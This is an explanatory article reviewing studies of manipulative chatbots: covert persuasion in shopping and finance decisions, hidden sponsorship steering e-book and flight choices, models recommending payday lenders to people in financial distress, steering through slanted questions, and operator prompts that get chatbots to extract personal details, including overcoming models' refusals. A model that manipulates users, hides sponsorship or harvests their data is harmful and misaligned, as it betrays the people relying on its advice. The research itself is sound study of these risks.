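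In the shopping decisions, people shifted towards a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative version, 59.6% with the version that had the list of tactics, and 28.3% with the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral version, but the categories in the paper's results add up to 100% only with 28.3%.) In the emotional decisions, the shares were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%, in the same order.

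The researchers looked at which option each person rated highest. The 61.4% includes people who moved from one harmful option to another, so it is not the share whom the chatbot talked out of a good choice. More than a quarter of shopping decisions got worse even with the neutral model, which was meant to help. The effect of the covert aim is the difference between the two figures, about 33 percentage points.

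The ratings themselves changed less. With the manipulative version, the promoted product's average rating rose from 5.5 to 7.0, and the good product's fell from 6.4 to 5.8. With the neutral version, the good product's average rating rose from 6.2 to 7.2. When options start with ratings this close, a modest change can alter which one comes first. The same may be true of a lot of real shopping.

The list of tactics again had no detectable additional effect. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to steer people. This slightly overstates their evidence, because even the simpler manipulative version had each participant's personality scores and instructions to consider the associated weaknesses. The goal-only chatbot in the Google DeepMind finance experiments supports the conclusion better, since its prompt forbade deception and it did nearly as well as the other version.

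### Real money for a real charity

Both studies relied on things that didn't exist, and neither compared the chatbot with a skilled person. The last of four experiments in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) addressed both limitations. The researchers worked with AppcoUK, a British fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023.

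Some participants had a text conversation with one of 18 canvassers from the firm, who earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Others talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. Participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or a machine. Afterwards, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children.

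People who had talked to Claude gave 21.3p more on average than the control group, and people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more. The claim that AI is about three times as effective as professional fundraisers comes from these figures. The difference of 14.7p is more certain than the ratio, because the canvassers' effect could be as low as 1.5p or as high as 11.6p. Claude's advantage came both from more people donating (6 percentage points more than with the canvassers) and from donors giving more (about 13p each).

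The canvassers may have been at a disadvantage, since they had to type and could not paste in prepared text. In the earlier experiments on political opinions, AI models persuaded people more than champion debaters did, while writing replies more than five times as long with almost no delay. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

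Claude was prompted to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. If the facts were true, this was rational persuasion, and giving 20p to a children's charity hardly harms the donor. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can change what people do with money, but not that it has to manipulate them to do so.

In the experiments on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that people changed their minds more when a persuader made more checkable claims, and that false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they had read was false. A dishonest operator could persuade customers just as well with many invented facts, and the customers would probably feel well informed.

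### Do these experiments exaggerate the danger?

Using invented options probably does make people easier to sway in some ways. People have no loyalty to a fund that didn't exist until the study began, and no past experience of it, for a chatbot to overcome. They can't look it up either. In the policy experiments, Akbulut and colleagues stopped participants from leaving the browser window so they couldn't discover that the campaign groups were fictitious. Nora, by contrast, could have opened another tab and found the independent tests.

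The sums were also tiny, and the money came from the researchers. People may be much more careful with a month's wages than with 50 cents of a bonus. Hackenburg and colleagues call their £1 decision low-stakes and acknowledge that the results may differ for large or regular donations.

Paid participants also give a chatbot more attention than real users might. Akbulut and colleagues required five exchanges and Sabour and colleagues required ten, while a real customer can close the chat after one. The political conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, which the researchers admit would be hard to reproduce with unpaid users.

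Changes in belief are poor predictors of behaviour. In the finance experiments, the share who switched was 30 points higher with the manipulative chatbot than with the cards, but the share who staked their bonus was only 10 points higher. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), from some of the same researchers as the donation experiment, found that conversations with an AI raised the signing of a real petition by 12.8 points. However, the effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, and the prompts that moved opinions most were no better at producing signatures. A shift on an opinion scale is therefore not a sound basis for predicting sales, in either direction.

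The effects also fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, an average shift of 12.9 points in political opinion had shrunk to 1.9. About four and a half months after their conversation, participants in the donation experiment received a new £1, and the researchers could not detect that those who had talked to Claude gave more of it than the others.

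The fading of a chatbot's influence matters much more for elections than for purchases. A shop needs Nora to prefer the Corvo only until she has paid for it, and a fraudster needs even less time if the victim's bank can't recall the payment.

The experiments may also understate the danger, partly because research ethics limited who could take part and how the chatbots could behave. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone with a physical or mental illness to protect them from distress, but those may be the people most at risk from a chatbot that urges them to buy a weight-loss drug. Akbulut and colleagues say they could make the model behave more aggressively towards simulated users than would have been acceptable with real ones, whereas a criminal would not need ethical approval to use such a model on real people.

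Akbulut and colleagues also compared their chatbot with one-sided cards, so their result leaves out the persuasion that one-sided text achieves without a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a fixed message written by an AI, which means the fixed message alone produced much of the persuasive effect. A comparison with balanced information would probably have shown a larger effect for the chatbot.

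Small effects can matter when a company has many customers. If a chatbot changed the decisions of two people in every hundred, most of these experiments would be too small to detect the effect reliably, but a shop with a million conversations a year would gain 20,000 sales.

The biggest gap in this research is that participants mostly talked for only minutes to a chatbot they had no history with, whereas a companion chatbot may talk to the same person every night for a year and remember what they said. A week-long study of trust, designed with scams in mind, is an exception. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the open questions.

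How much weight to give each side depends on the harm. For a cheap, one-off purchase of an unfamiliar product, laboratory experiments resemble real life fairly well, and an experiment on shopping for books resembles it more closely. The real effect is probably somewhat smaller than the measured one, because customers can leave or look things up. For someone who loses their savings after weeks of friendly messages, the experiments leave out nearly everything that made the loss possible, so their modest results don't show that the risk is small. No ethical experiment could let a chatbot persuade people to give up their savings, so evidence on losses that large has to come mainly from real cases.

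## How far can a shopping chatbot steer what people buy?

Most of the experiments so far used funds, supplements and products that didn't exist. In January and February 2026, researchers at Princeton University instead had 2,012 people choose a real e-book that they expected to receive. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that a chatbot told to promote certain books got most people to pick one of them, and that few people noticed the promotion.

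### A real book and a hidden sponsor

The participants lived in the US and read e-books at least one or two days a week. They chose from 5,495 books, with an average price of $7.40, taken from two lists of the best books of recent decades on the website Goodreads. Software randomly picked one in five of the books each person saw and treated them as sponsored. No publisher had paid for this, and the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest. Someone choosing without influence would therefore pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

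Some people used an ordinary search page, which listed ten books at a time with the two sponsored ones at the top. Everyone else talked to a chatbot that showed five books at a time, one of them sponsored. In the placement condition, the sponsored book came first, but the chatbot used the catalogue's descriptions. The persuasion condition had the same layout, but the system prompt told the model to nudge people strongly towards sponsored books and never mention the sponsorship.

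The two remaining conditions, which ran a few weeks later, changed how visible the promotion was. In one, people read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each of those books. In the other, the system prompt told the model to persuade people without raising suspicion and to write descriptions of similar length for every book. The model in the ordinary persuasion condition was also told not to disclose sponsorship, but it wasn't told to be subtle.

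The table converts the results into what would happen to 1,000 shoppers in each condition.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Excess over the 200 expected by chance | Said they noticed bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 224 | 24 | 117 |
| Chatbot, placement only | 268 | 68 | 107 |
| Chatbot, persuasion | 612 | 412 | 223 |
| Chatbot, persuasion with warning and label | 555 | 355 | 399 |
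| Chatbot, concealed persuasion | 407 | 207 | 146 |

Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself. Placement in the chat did not do detectably better than placement on the search page, where the excess of 24 could easily be due to chance. The large increase, from 268 to 612, came from a few paragraphs in the system prompt.

Without steering, about 800 of the 1,000 shoppers would have picked a book that wasn't sponsored. The persuasive chatbot led about 412 of them, or roughly half, to choose a sponsored one instead, assuming it put hardly anyone off a sponsored book they would otherwise have chosen. The rate of sponsored choices was 61.2% with the persuasive chatbot and 22.4% on the search page, a difference of about 39 percentage points. Salvi and colleagues correctly say that persuasion "nearly triples" the search page rate, but the difference is easier to interpret because both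 rates include the 20% who would have chosen a sponsored book anyway.

Combining the last column with the others doesn't show exactly how many people the chatbot steered without their knowledge. In the persuasion condition, 612 people chose sponsored books and 22.3% of participants noticed bias. The number who chose a sponsored book without noticing bias could be anywhere from 389, if everyone who noticed bias chose one, to 612, if none of them did. Multiplying 612 by the 77.7% who didn't notice bias gives about 476, but this assumes that people who noticed bias chose sponsored books as often as people who didn't. All of these counts also include people who would have chosen a sponsored book without being steered.

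Asking people whether they noticed bias is also an imprecise way to measure detection. About 11% said they had noticed some even when the chatbot used neutral descriptions, and when the researchers asked search-page users which books the page had favoured, their answers were little better than guesses. But in the persuasion condition, about 80% of the books named by people who noticed bias were sponsored.

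Concealment cut the imaginary sponsor's gain by about half, but it also lowered the share of people who noticed anything to 14.6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the share with neutral descriptions. A shop worried about its reputation might accept a smaller gain to avoid being noticed.

The researchers randomly assigned each chatbot user to Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b. They found no reliable differences between the five models, but each condition had only about 80 people per model, too few to detect small differences.

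### Faint praise for the alternatives

To find out how the models persuaded people, Salvi and colleagues listed eleven tactics, six for making a book sound better and five for making it sound worse. Three other language models then checked every book description in the persuasion conversations for these tactics, and a tactic counted only if all three found it.

In the persuasion condition without a label, the models almost always gave sponsored books emotional or exaggerated praise and rarely did so for other books, a gap of 96 percentage points. They also more often tied sponsored books to the shopper's stated tastes (a gap of 65 points) and made claims about the books' reception that the catalogue could not confirm (43 points). They seldom lied outright about a sponsored book, such as by inflating its rating or inventing an award (3 points).

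The chatbot gave unsponsored books warnings or lukewarm remarks that it mostly left out for sponsored ones (a gap of 55 points). It was also more likely to give unsponsored books a flat line that read like a genre label (a gap of 42 points). On average, it wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one.

Salvi and colleagues then examined which tactics were associated with sponsored choices, and the strongest predictor was adding caveats to the alternatives. The estimated chance of a sponsored choice was about 21 percentage points higher when the model hedged only about the unsponsored books than when it treated all the books alike. The increase was 19 points for flat descriptions of the alternatives and 12 for appeals to personal taste. Praise for the sponsored book had no detectable association with choice, but nearly every sponsored book got praise, so there were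 too few conversations without it to tell whether it helped.

Nora's chatbot did something similar when it called the Alder fine for a home without pets. Shoppers who have learned to distrust gushing praise may still trust a mild warning because it sounds candid.

These figures are associations, because the models chose their own tactics during each conversation. Suppose someone asks for a funny novel about sailing, and the randomly sponsored book is the only one in the list. The model will express reservations about the other four books, and the shopper will choose the sponsored one, even if the reservations had no effect. To establish cause, researchers would have to assign the tactics at random, for instance by making one chatbot express reservations about the alternatives and forbidding another to. The figures for individual tactics are also fragile, because no single tactic stood out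 clearly once Salvi and colleagues added measures of writing style, such as length and confidence, to the same analysis.

The evidence is better that the tactics mattered together. Whether the chatbot was instructed to be subtle did not depend on anything the shopper said, and the instruction made its descriptions less one-sided and reduced the number of sponsored choices. Differences in tactics statistically accounted for a little over half of the fall in sponsored choices.

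### Were the shoppers harmed?

After choosing a book, each person could keep it or take $1 instead. About 38% kept it in the persuasion condition, compared with 33% on the search page and 30% with placement only. These differences could all be due to chance, but people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot showed no sign of being more eager to give up their choice. They were also about as confident as everyone else that the book would suit them. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had created real conviction.

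The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again. The share of people keeping their book fell by about five points in all three persuasion conditions, for example from 37.6% to 32.4% in the condition without a label. It also fell by three points in the placement-only condition, where few people can have been steered, so some of the drop may reflect annoyance at the experiment rather than second thoughts about the book.

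The dollar test is weaker evidence of no harm than it first appears, because it measures whether participants valued the book at more than a dollar, not whether it was the best book they could have had. Even on the search page, two in three participants preferred a dollar to a book worth several, so most didn't value their choice highly to begin with. A shopper who never gets a fair description of the other four books also can't tell whether one of them would have suited her better.

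The design also kept any harm small. Every title came from a list of favourites, the sponsorship was random, and nobody paid. A real shop would be more likely to promote whatever earned it the most, as Nora's did, and the customer would be paying. The participants had also agreed not to look the books up elsewhere, which real customers are free to do. (In the end the researchers could not deliver the e-books and paid out their price in cash, but neither they nor the participants knew this during the experiment.)

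One can see this as ordinary salesmanship. Publishers pay bookshops to display some titles on the front table, and nobody expects a shop assistant to describe every novel at equal length. Chatbot users enjoyed the experience more than search-page users, rating it about 4.1 out of 5 against 3.8. All the books came from lists of readers' favourites, and the chatbot told few outright lies.

The case for calling it manipulation depends on the sponsorship being random. Software picked the sponsored books at random, so the model's extra enthusiasm was no evidence of which book was better. Shoppers still received it as advice, along with caveats about the alternatives that the model would have attached to other books if the selection had been different. By Noggle's test, the chatbot was making people keener on one book, and more doubtful about four others, than the facts justified. Its unconfirmable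 claims about reviews and popularity also come close to the misrepresentation in El-Sayed and colleagues' definition.

"Salesmanship" seems the right word for the placement condition, since the descriptions were the same for every book. "Manipulation" fits the unlabelled persuasion conditions better, even if the typical shopper lost only the chance of a slightly better novel. The labelled condition is the hardest to classify because the shoppers knew that the chatbot favoured certain books.

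### What a "Sponsored" label does

Websites usually label advertising, and regulators often require them to. Salvi and colleagues expected the label and the warning to reduce the chatbot's influence. The share choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, but that drop could be chance. Allowing for the number of comparisons they made, the true effect could be anything from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 4. This label left most of the chatbot's influence intact, but the experiment doesn't show that labels in general are useless.

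One possible reason is that the model could explain away the label, and it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Another is that the label applied only to the book, not to the chatbot's argument for it, so a shopper could see that a thriller was sponsored without realising that this was why the chatbot had called the other four books slow.

When the researchers later told everyone the full story, people who had seen labels all along abandoned their books at the same rate as people who hadn't. They had apparently learned something that the label didn't convey. This counts against the possibility that they had understood the label and didn't mind because the book was free and sounded good, which would have been a reasonable choice and would have meant the label worked.

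Only 40% of people in the labelled condition said they noticed any bias, even though all of them had read the warning. Some may not have considered it bias for a shop to promote a product openly.

In an earlier experiment, *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested advertisements in general conversation, where people may not expect to shop. Its chatbot looked like ChatGPT and worked product mentions into its replies. Someone asking for help planning a trip, for example, might get a useful itinerary with a travel company recommended halfway through. For each request, a language model assigned one of 576 topics, and the software picked one of that topic's ten brands at random, imitating the auctions in which advertisers bid for space on websites. The model also inferred the user's interests, demographics and personality from the chat and used this profile to tailor the advertisement.

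The 179 participants used a version of the chatbot with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or disclosed advertisements. Even with the disclosure, about 49% of participants noticed no advertisements. Many noticed the chatbot mention a product but didn't think of it as advertising. Very few clicked on the disclosure, and several instead asked the chatbot about its advertising. This suggests that a notice in the corner of the screen is in the wrong place, though an operator that wanted to hide its advertising could tell the chatbot how to answer such questions.

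Participants rated replies with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than replies without ads. When they learned about the advertising, they called it manipulative and intrusive. An operator that looked only at user ratings would conclude that hidden advertising improved its product.

Disclosures mostly did not change people's behavior in either experiment, but for different reasons. Many of Tang and colleagues' participants missed the advertisement. Salvi and colleagues' participants had a warning and a label next to each sponsored book, so a larger or brighter label would probably not have helped much.

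### When the company only drops a hint

Salvi and colleagues ordered their models to persuade and told them that the participants had consented to deception. Many real operators would probably write something milder, and a model might then put the customer first. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested this with 23 models from seven families. The researchers wrote the customers' messages themselves instead of recruiting participants, so the results show what chatbots recommend, not what people buy.

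In the main experiment, each model acted as an assistant on a flight-booking site, with instructions in its system prompt to prioritise sponsoring airlines. A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day. The model could choose between a sponsoring airline's flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and a similar flight from another airline at $500 to $699. Wu and colleagues describe the sponsored flight as almost twice as expensive, but at these prices it usually cost more than double.

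Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Among the newer models, Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Two rewordings of the request that models favour sponsors made no detectable difference.

The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed better off. They recommended it 64% of the time to customers such as neurosurgeons and senior attorneys, and 49% of the time to customers such as warehouse workers and single parents. The gap was very large for some models, including Gemini 3 Pro, which recommended the flight to 74% of the better-off customers and to either 27% or none of the poorer ones (the paper gives both figures). When models reasoned before answering, they became about 17 percentage points more likely to recommend it to the better-off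 customers.

Wealth was not the only difference between these customers. The better-off ones were flying to a concert or a holiday, while the poorer ones had to deal with a family emergency or a problem with a landlord. A model might recommend the cheap flight out of sympathy for the emergency. Wu and colleagues partly dealt with this in a follow-up, in which they stated how much money the customer had and what commission the site would earn. They summarised each model's choices with an equation:

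P(sponsored) = σ(α + β(c₀ − c₁)/w + γrc₁)

Here c₀ is the price of the cheap flight, c₁ the price of the sponsored one, w the customer's wealth and r the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model's general lean towards sponsors is α, its sensitivity to the customer's extra cost is β, and its sensitivity to the site's commission is γ. The equation treats the extra cost as a share of the customer's wealth, so a difference of $750 is 75% for someone with $1,000 but under 1% for someone with $100,000.

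Most models strongly favoured the sponsor from the start, though somewhat less when the extra cost would hurt the customer. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% had a less consistent effect, perhaps because models that already favoured the sponsor nearly every time couldn't do so much more often. Even when the customer could afford only the cheap flight, the models recommended the expensive one 21% of the time on average.

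An operator could try to protect its customers by instructing the chatbot to act only in their interests. This worked to some degree with many models, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly became more likely to recommend the sponsored flight, often doing so in over 90% of trials. An operator would therefore need to test the instruction on its own model before relying on it.

#### Interrupted purchases and missing details

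In another experiment, the customer had already chosen the cheap airline and asked the assistant to book it. Every model brought up the sponsored flight at least some of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast always did, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of cases, depending on the customer and on whether it reasoned first. The sponsored flights were no better and cost far more. Mentioning them is a minor fault, but Grok 4.1 Fast also described them more favourably than the customer's own choice about 95% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did.

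Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, but when the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they omitted its price in about 21% of cases on average. Most of these omissions came from older and weaker models. GPT-3.5 omitted the price about 92% of the time, while the leading models nearly always gave it, though Qwen 3 Next, a newer model, also omitted it in 24% of cases.

Even the leading models failed to disclose that an airline was a sponsor 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, which looked best on most other measures, failed to disclose it 98% of the time. The system prompt told the models neither to hide the sponsorship nor to disclose it. A customer who learns the price can compare the two flights, but can't tell why the chatbot brought up the second one without knowing about the sponsorship.

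#### Sponsors that harm the customer

The last experiments used a general assistant whose system prompt contained instructions to promote its sponsors when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. When the sponsors were study services and a student asked for help with a maths problem, every model attempted the problem, but several also advertised a service the student no longer needed.

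The researchers then made two payday lenders the sponsors. Payday lenders offer short-term loans at very high cost. The customers were short of money for things like rent, a car repair or a younger brother's insulin, and one had just gambled away his savings. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the lenders at most 1% of the time. Each of the other nine models did so more than 60% of the time, although the instruction let them refuse simply by judging that a payday loan would not benefit the user.

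The wide spread between models is probably the most durable result here, since companies replace their models every few months and the individual scores will soon be out of date. Comparing the two studies also suggests that a model's restraint may depend on its instructions. Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro favoured the sponsor less than most models did when the system prompt only hinted that they should. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, which gave models firm orders and told them users had agreed to deception, neither was detectably less persuasive than the others. A dishonest shop could put the same assurance in its own system prompt, and the model could not check it.

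### Steering by the choice of questions

The operator can also steer customers through the questions the chatbot asks before recommending anything, because those questions determine which needs come up. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) simulated a shopping agent that was biased only in its questions. The study had no human subjects, and Li invented the products, the shoppers and the scores for how well a product suited them.

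In one example, two pairs of headphones have equal battery life. The sponsored pair is far more comfortable, and its rival is far better on another quality. The agent asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares most about comfort answers "comfort", and so does a shopper who cares most about the rival's strength but ranks comfort above battery life. A separate model, which has no information about the sponsorship, uses the answers correctly and recommends the sponsored pair to both shoppers, though it suits only the one who cares most about comfort.

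In 40 test cases, the recommending model chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question and 70% of the time after a slanted one. The slanted question left the simulated shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. The effect appeared only with an explicit instruction to ask about the sponsored product's strength and omit the rival's. When Li told the model only to stay helpful and that the platform would benefit from selling one product, its questions did not change any choices. Wu and colleagues' mild instruction did change recommendations, but the two set-ups differ in too many ways to say why the results differed.

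All 40 cases follow one template, so the jump from 40% to 70% doesn't show how often this would work on real shoppers. The simulation does show that the method is possible and hard to spot. Another language model judged 20 of the slanted conversations and found every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said. It noticed the problem only when separately assessing whether the question had covered the important differences between the products. An auditor who checks a chatbot's answers for errors, as one might with Nora's chatbot, would miss this kind of steering.

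### Advertising in ChatGPT and its rivals

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called advertising a last resort. The test began in February with adults in the US who used the free version or the cheapest paid plan. OpenAI said that the advertisements would be labelled, appear below ChatGPT's answers and depend partly on the topic of the conversation. It promised that advertising would not influence the answers and that the company would not sell users' data to advertisers.

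Anthropic took the opposite position the same month, promising that Claude would stay free of advertisements and that advertisers would not influence its replies.

Google has shown advertisements in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, since October 2024, and labels them as sponsored. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to decide which posts and advertisements to show them on its apps. Using conversations this way gives Meta a reason to keep people talking, though it doesn't require any bias in the assistant's replies. Tang and colleagues reported in 2024 that Microsoft's Copilot and Quora's chatbot service, Poe, already used chat history to personalise advertisements.

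If OpenAI keeps its promise, the 61% result for persuasion doesn't apply to ChatGPT. A labelled advertisement below an independent answer is closer to Salvi and colleagues' placement condition, where the chatbot described every book neutrally and 27% of people chose a sponsored one. The advertisement may have even less influence, because in that condition the sponsored book was among the chatbot's own suggestions. The danger would come from letting advertisers influence the answer itself. The experiments show that this requires only some extra text in the system prompt.

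OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT also doesn't cover the shops and travel sites that run their own chatbots on its models, and Nora's shop made her no promise of its own.

Outsiders would struggle to check whether a company was keeping such a promise. If ChatGPT praises a mattress whose maker advertises with OpenAI, the mattress may simply be good. Salvi and colleagues could rule this out because they assigned sponsorship at random. An outside tester can't do that, but could ask the same questions many times before and after a brand starts advertising and see whether the answers shift in its favour.

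## How do chatbots get people to reveal personal information?

An operator can use a system prompt to make a chatbot collect personal information from its users. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works by randomly assigning 502 people to one of twelve chatbots, nine of which had hidden instructions to ask for personal details.

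### Four ways of asking

Each of the twelve chatbots paired one of four system prompts with one of three freely downloadable models: a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3, and a small model from the French company Mistral. All three models refused a plain instruction to ask users for personal information, so the researchers first had to overcome those refusals.

One prompt set up an ordinary chat. Another instructed the chatbot to ask directly for personal details in every exchange. A third instructed it to help first and ask afterwards, so a user who wanted a reading list would get one and then a question about herself. This third approach relies on people's willingness to give up some privacy for something useful.

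The last prompt added sympathy. The chatbot still helped people and asked for personal information, but it also comforted them, told short stories about others in a similar position, avoided judging them and assured them of confidentiality.

Participants could talk about anything and knew only that the study was about their experience of using a chatbot. Afterwards, the researchers explained the real purpose and let people withdraw their data. A program then searched the conversations for 103 kinds of personal information, from names to credit card numbers. Its results closely matched those of a researcher who checked 60 conversations by hand.

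### What people gave away

The last column of the table covers 40 people whom the researchers caught giving false details, mostly by comparing their answers with their profiles on Prolific.

| Approach | Personal details disclosed | Perceived privacy risk | Trust | People caught giving false details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Almost none | Lower than for asking outright or helping first | Higher than for asking outright or helping first | 3 |
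| Asking outright | Most, level with helping first | High | Lower than for ordinary chat or sympathy | 16 |
| Helping first, then asking | Most, level with asking outright | High | Lower than for ordinary chat | 17 |
| Sympathy and shared stories | More than ordinary chat, less than the other two | Lower than for asking outright or helping first | No detectable difference from ordinary chat | 4 |

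People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, followed by their gender, nationality and job title. Some also disclosed health conditions or income. The two blunter approaches may have produced such similar results because the chatbots behaved alike. In about 54% of conversations, a chatbot told only to ask for details helped the person first.

The sympathetic chatbots collected fewer details than either of the blunter types, although Desmarais (2025), in the Euronews report *‘Malicious’ AI chatbots want to trick people into revealing private information*, wrote that they extracted the most information. The paper's abstract also calls the sympathetic approach the most effective, but that claim depends on how truthful people were. The program counted false details along with true ones, so the blunter chatbots' lead in accurate information is probably smaller than their lead in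 the raw counts, though forty people are too few to estimate how much smaller.

Zhan and colleagues also gave 50 other people a form that promised a more personalised chat in return for their details. Only 12 (24%) disclosed anything, and the three who completed every field all lied. Of the 43 people who talked to the sympathetic version of the large model, 40 disclosed something. The comparison slightly favours the chatbots, because the form had a button for skipping it and offered no help before asking. But a form can't follow up on an answer. One person wrote "I like country music" on the form, while a participant who asked a chatbot for honeymoon advice told it that the couple had met at 16 and that a parent opposed the marriage.

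The large model collected more personal information than either small one. People said it asked for too much, and several complained about getting many questions at once, but they didn't rate it as a greater privacy risk. It was also better at conversation. Mistral's model usually asked for details in the first two or three exchanges and then went back to just answering questions, so part of the difference between models came from how long they followed their instructions.

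### The "12.5 times" figure

The experiment became known for the claim that malicious chatbots can get users to reveal "up to 12.5 times more" personal information. The figure appears in King's College London's announcement, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), which doesn't specify what was being compared. It isn't in the paper or the researchers' conference slides.

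The 12.5 figure presumably compares one of the instructed chatbots with an ordinary one. If so, it is unstable, because people told the ordinary chatbots almost nothing, and when the divisor is close to zero, a small change in it changes the ratio a lot. For example, if people disclosed 0.4 details on average to an ordinary chatbot and 5 to an instructed one, the ratio would be 12.5. If they disclosed 0.8 to the ordinary chatbot instead, the ratio would fall to about 6, though the instructed chatbot would have collected just as much. "Up to" also suggests that 12.5 was the highest of several ratios. The paper does support the weaker claim that the instructed chatbots collected many details from people who would otherwise have given very few.

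### Why sympathy felt safe

The sympathetic chatbots seemed less risky even though the study found no detectable difference in how often the three kinds of instructed chatbot asked for personal data. Participants found the sympathetic chatbots' questions about as relevant and justified as an ordinary chatbot's, but they often found the blunter chatbots' questions abrupt or beside the point.

People seem to have judged the risk by how the chatbot asked, because they couldn't see where their answers went. One participant was reassured because the chatbot had asked in a "polite and kind manner". José Such, one of the researchers, says people notice something odd about some of the approaches but follow a sociable conversation naturally (*Beware of IA chatbots!*, a 2025 statement from his university, UPV in Valencia).

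There is also an old social habit at work. People tend to answer a confidence with one of their own, and earlier research on online forums and spoken dialogue systems had linked this kind of reciprocity to disclosure. A chatbot can set it off with a story about someone else's divorce, even an invented one. (Criminals who pose as friends or partners rely on the same habit.)

This explanation isn't certain, for two reasons. The sympathetic chatbots collected fewer details than the blunter ones, so people may have felt safer partly because they had given less away. The prompt also combined comfort, stories, lack of judgement and a promise of confidentiality, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. A few participants found the stories artificial, but nobody complained about the supportive tone.

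The three models came out between December 2023 and April 2024. Newer ones might refuse such instructions more firmly or follow them more skillfully. *Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025), by a different team, is the closest thing to a replication. It tested GPT-4o and two Qwen models on 84 people. This extends the finding to a commercial system, but GPT-4o also came out in 2024, so the evidence is still not up to date.

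In that study, a chatbot that adapted its approach to each person obtained the kind of information it targeted 73.3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report that conversational strategies increased disclosure of targeted information by 205.4%, roughly tripling it, compared with a chatbot that hid its aim but used no strategy. The 205.4% presumably refers to the amount of information, because the simpler chatbot already obtained private information in 54.8% of cases, a rate that couldn't triple. Again, people didn't detect the manipulation. They rated the manipulative chatbots as more empathetic and trustworthy, and often assumed that the questions were necessary for good advice.

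### How harmless answers add up

Facts that may seem harmless to share, such as age, hobbies and job title, can together identify someone who never gives her name, as another invented case illustrates.

Nora can't sleep, so she tries a free wellbeing chatbot whose operator wants to collect users' personal details. She writes that she has woken at four every morning since her divorce. The chatbot says it is sorry and suggests getting up for a while. It adds that many nurses and teachers have the same trouble, and asks whether her job is stressful too. Nora replies that she runs the music department at a secondary school and has a concert coming up.

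The chatbot expresses sympathy about the concert and asks the user if a long commute makes her mornings worse. She says it's only ten minutes on the ferry. The chatbot then tells her about a man who slept badly for a year after changing jobs, and asks how long she has been in her own job. She says she started in September. Finally, it asks whether a doctor has given her anything, and she names her sleeping tablets.

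Nora would probably have refused to give her name or her employer's, but her other answers could still identify her. Suppose her country has 4,000 secondary schools, and so about 4,000 heads of music. If only eight of those schools are a short ferry ride from where their staff live, her answer about the journey narrows the candidates to eight. If only one of the eight appointed a new head of music last September, her next answer narrows them to one, and the school's website gives her name. The operator can now link that name to a divorce, a sleep problem and a prescription.

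A good doctor or a kind friend might have asked any of these questions, so Nora couldn't have protected herself just by refusing to answer irrelevant ones. Lying about her age wouldn't have helped either, since the search didn't use it. Zhan and colleagues point to earlier research in which language models inferred details such as location and income from people's writing, so an operator wouldn't need a person to make these inferences.

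The researchers considered publishing the conversations with identifying details removed, which participants had agreed to, but decided against it because a career history can identify someone without naming them. In their made-up example, anyone could search LinkedIn for an academic who finished a doctorate in 2015, became an assistant professor in 2018, started a popular online course in 2020 and moved to a senior job in industry in early 2023.

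### What people tell ordinary chatbots

People also disclose a lot of personal information to chatbots that weren't built to extract it. *Chatbot Confessions* (2026) examined 100,342 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini had shared, and found that 8,131 of them (8%) created privacy risks by disclosing private or sensitive data. Conversations that users don't share may well contain more.

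In surveys, people describe themselves as fairly careful about what they share with chatbots. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) questioned 906 adults who used chatbots at least once a week, drawn from a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults in mid-2024. Half said they removed sensitive information from what they typed, and most said they didn't share sensitive data, though a few had shared things like passwords.

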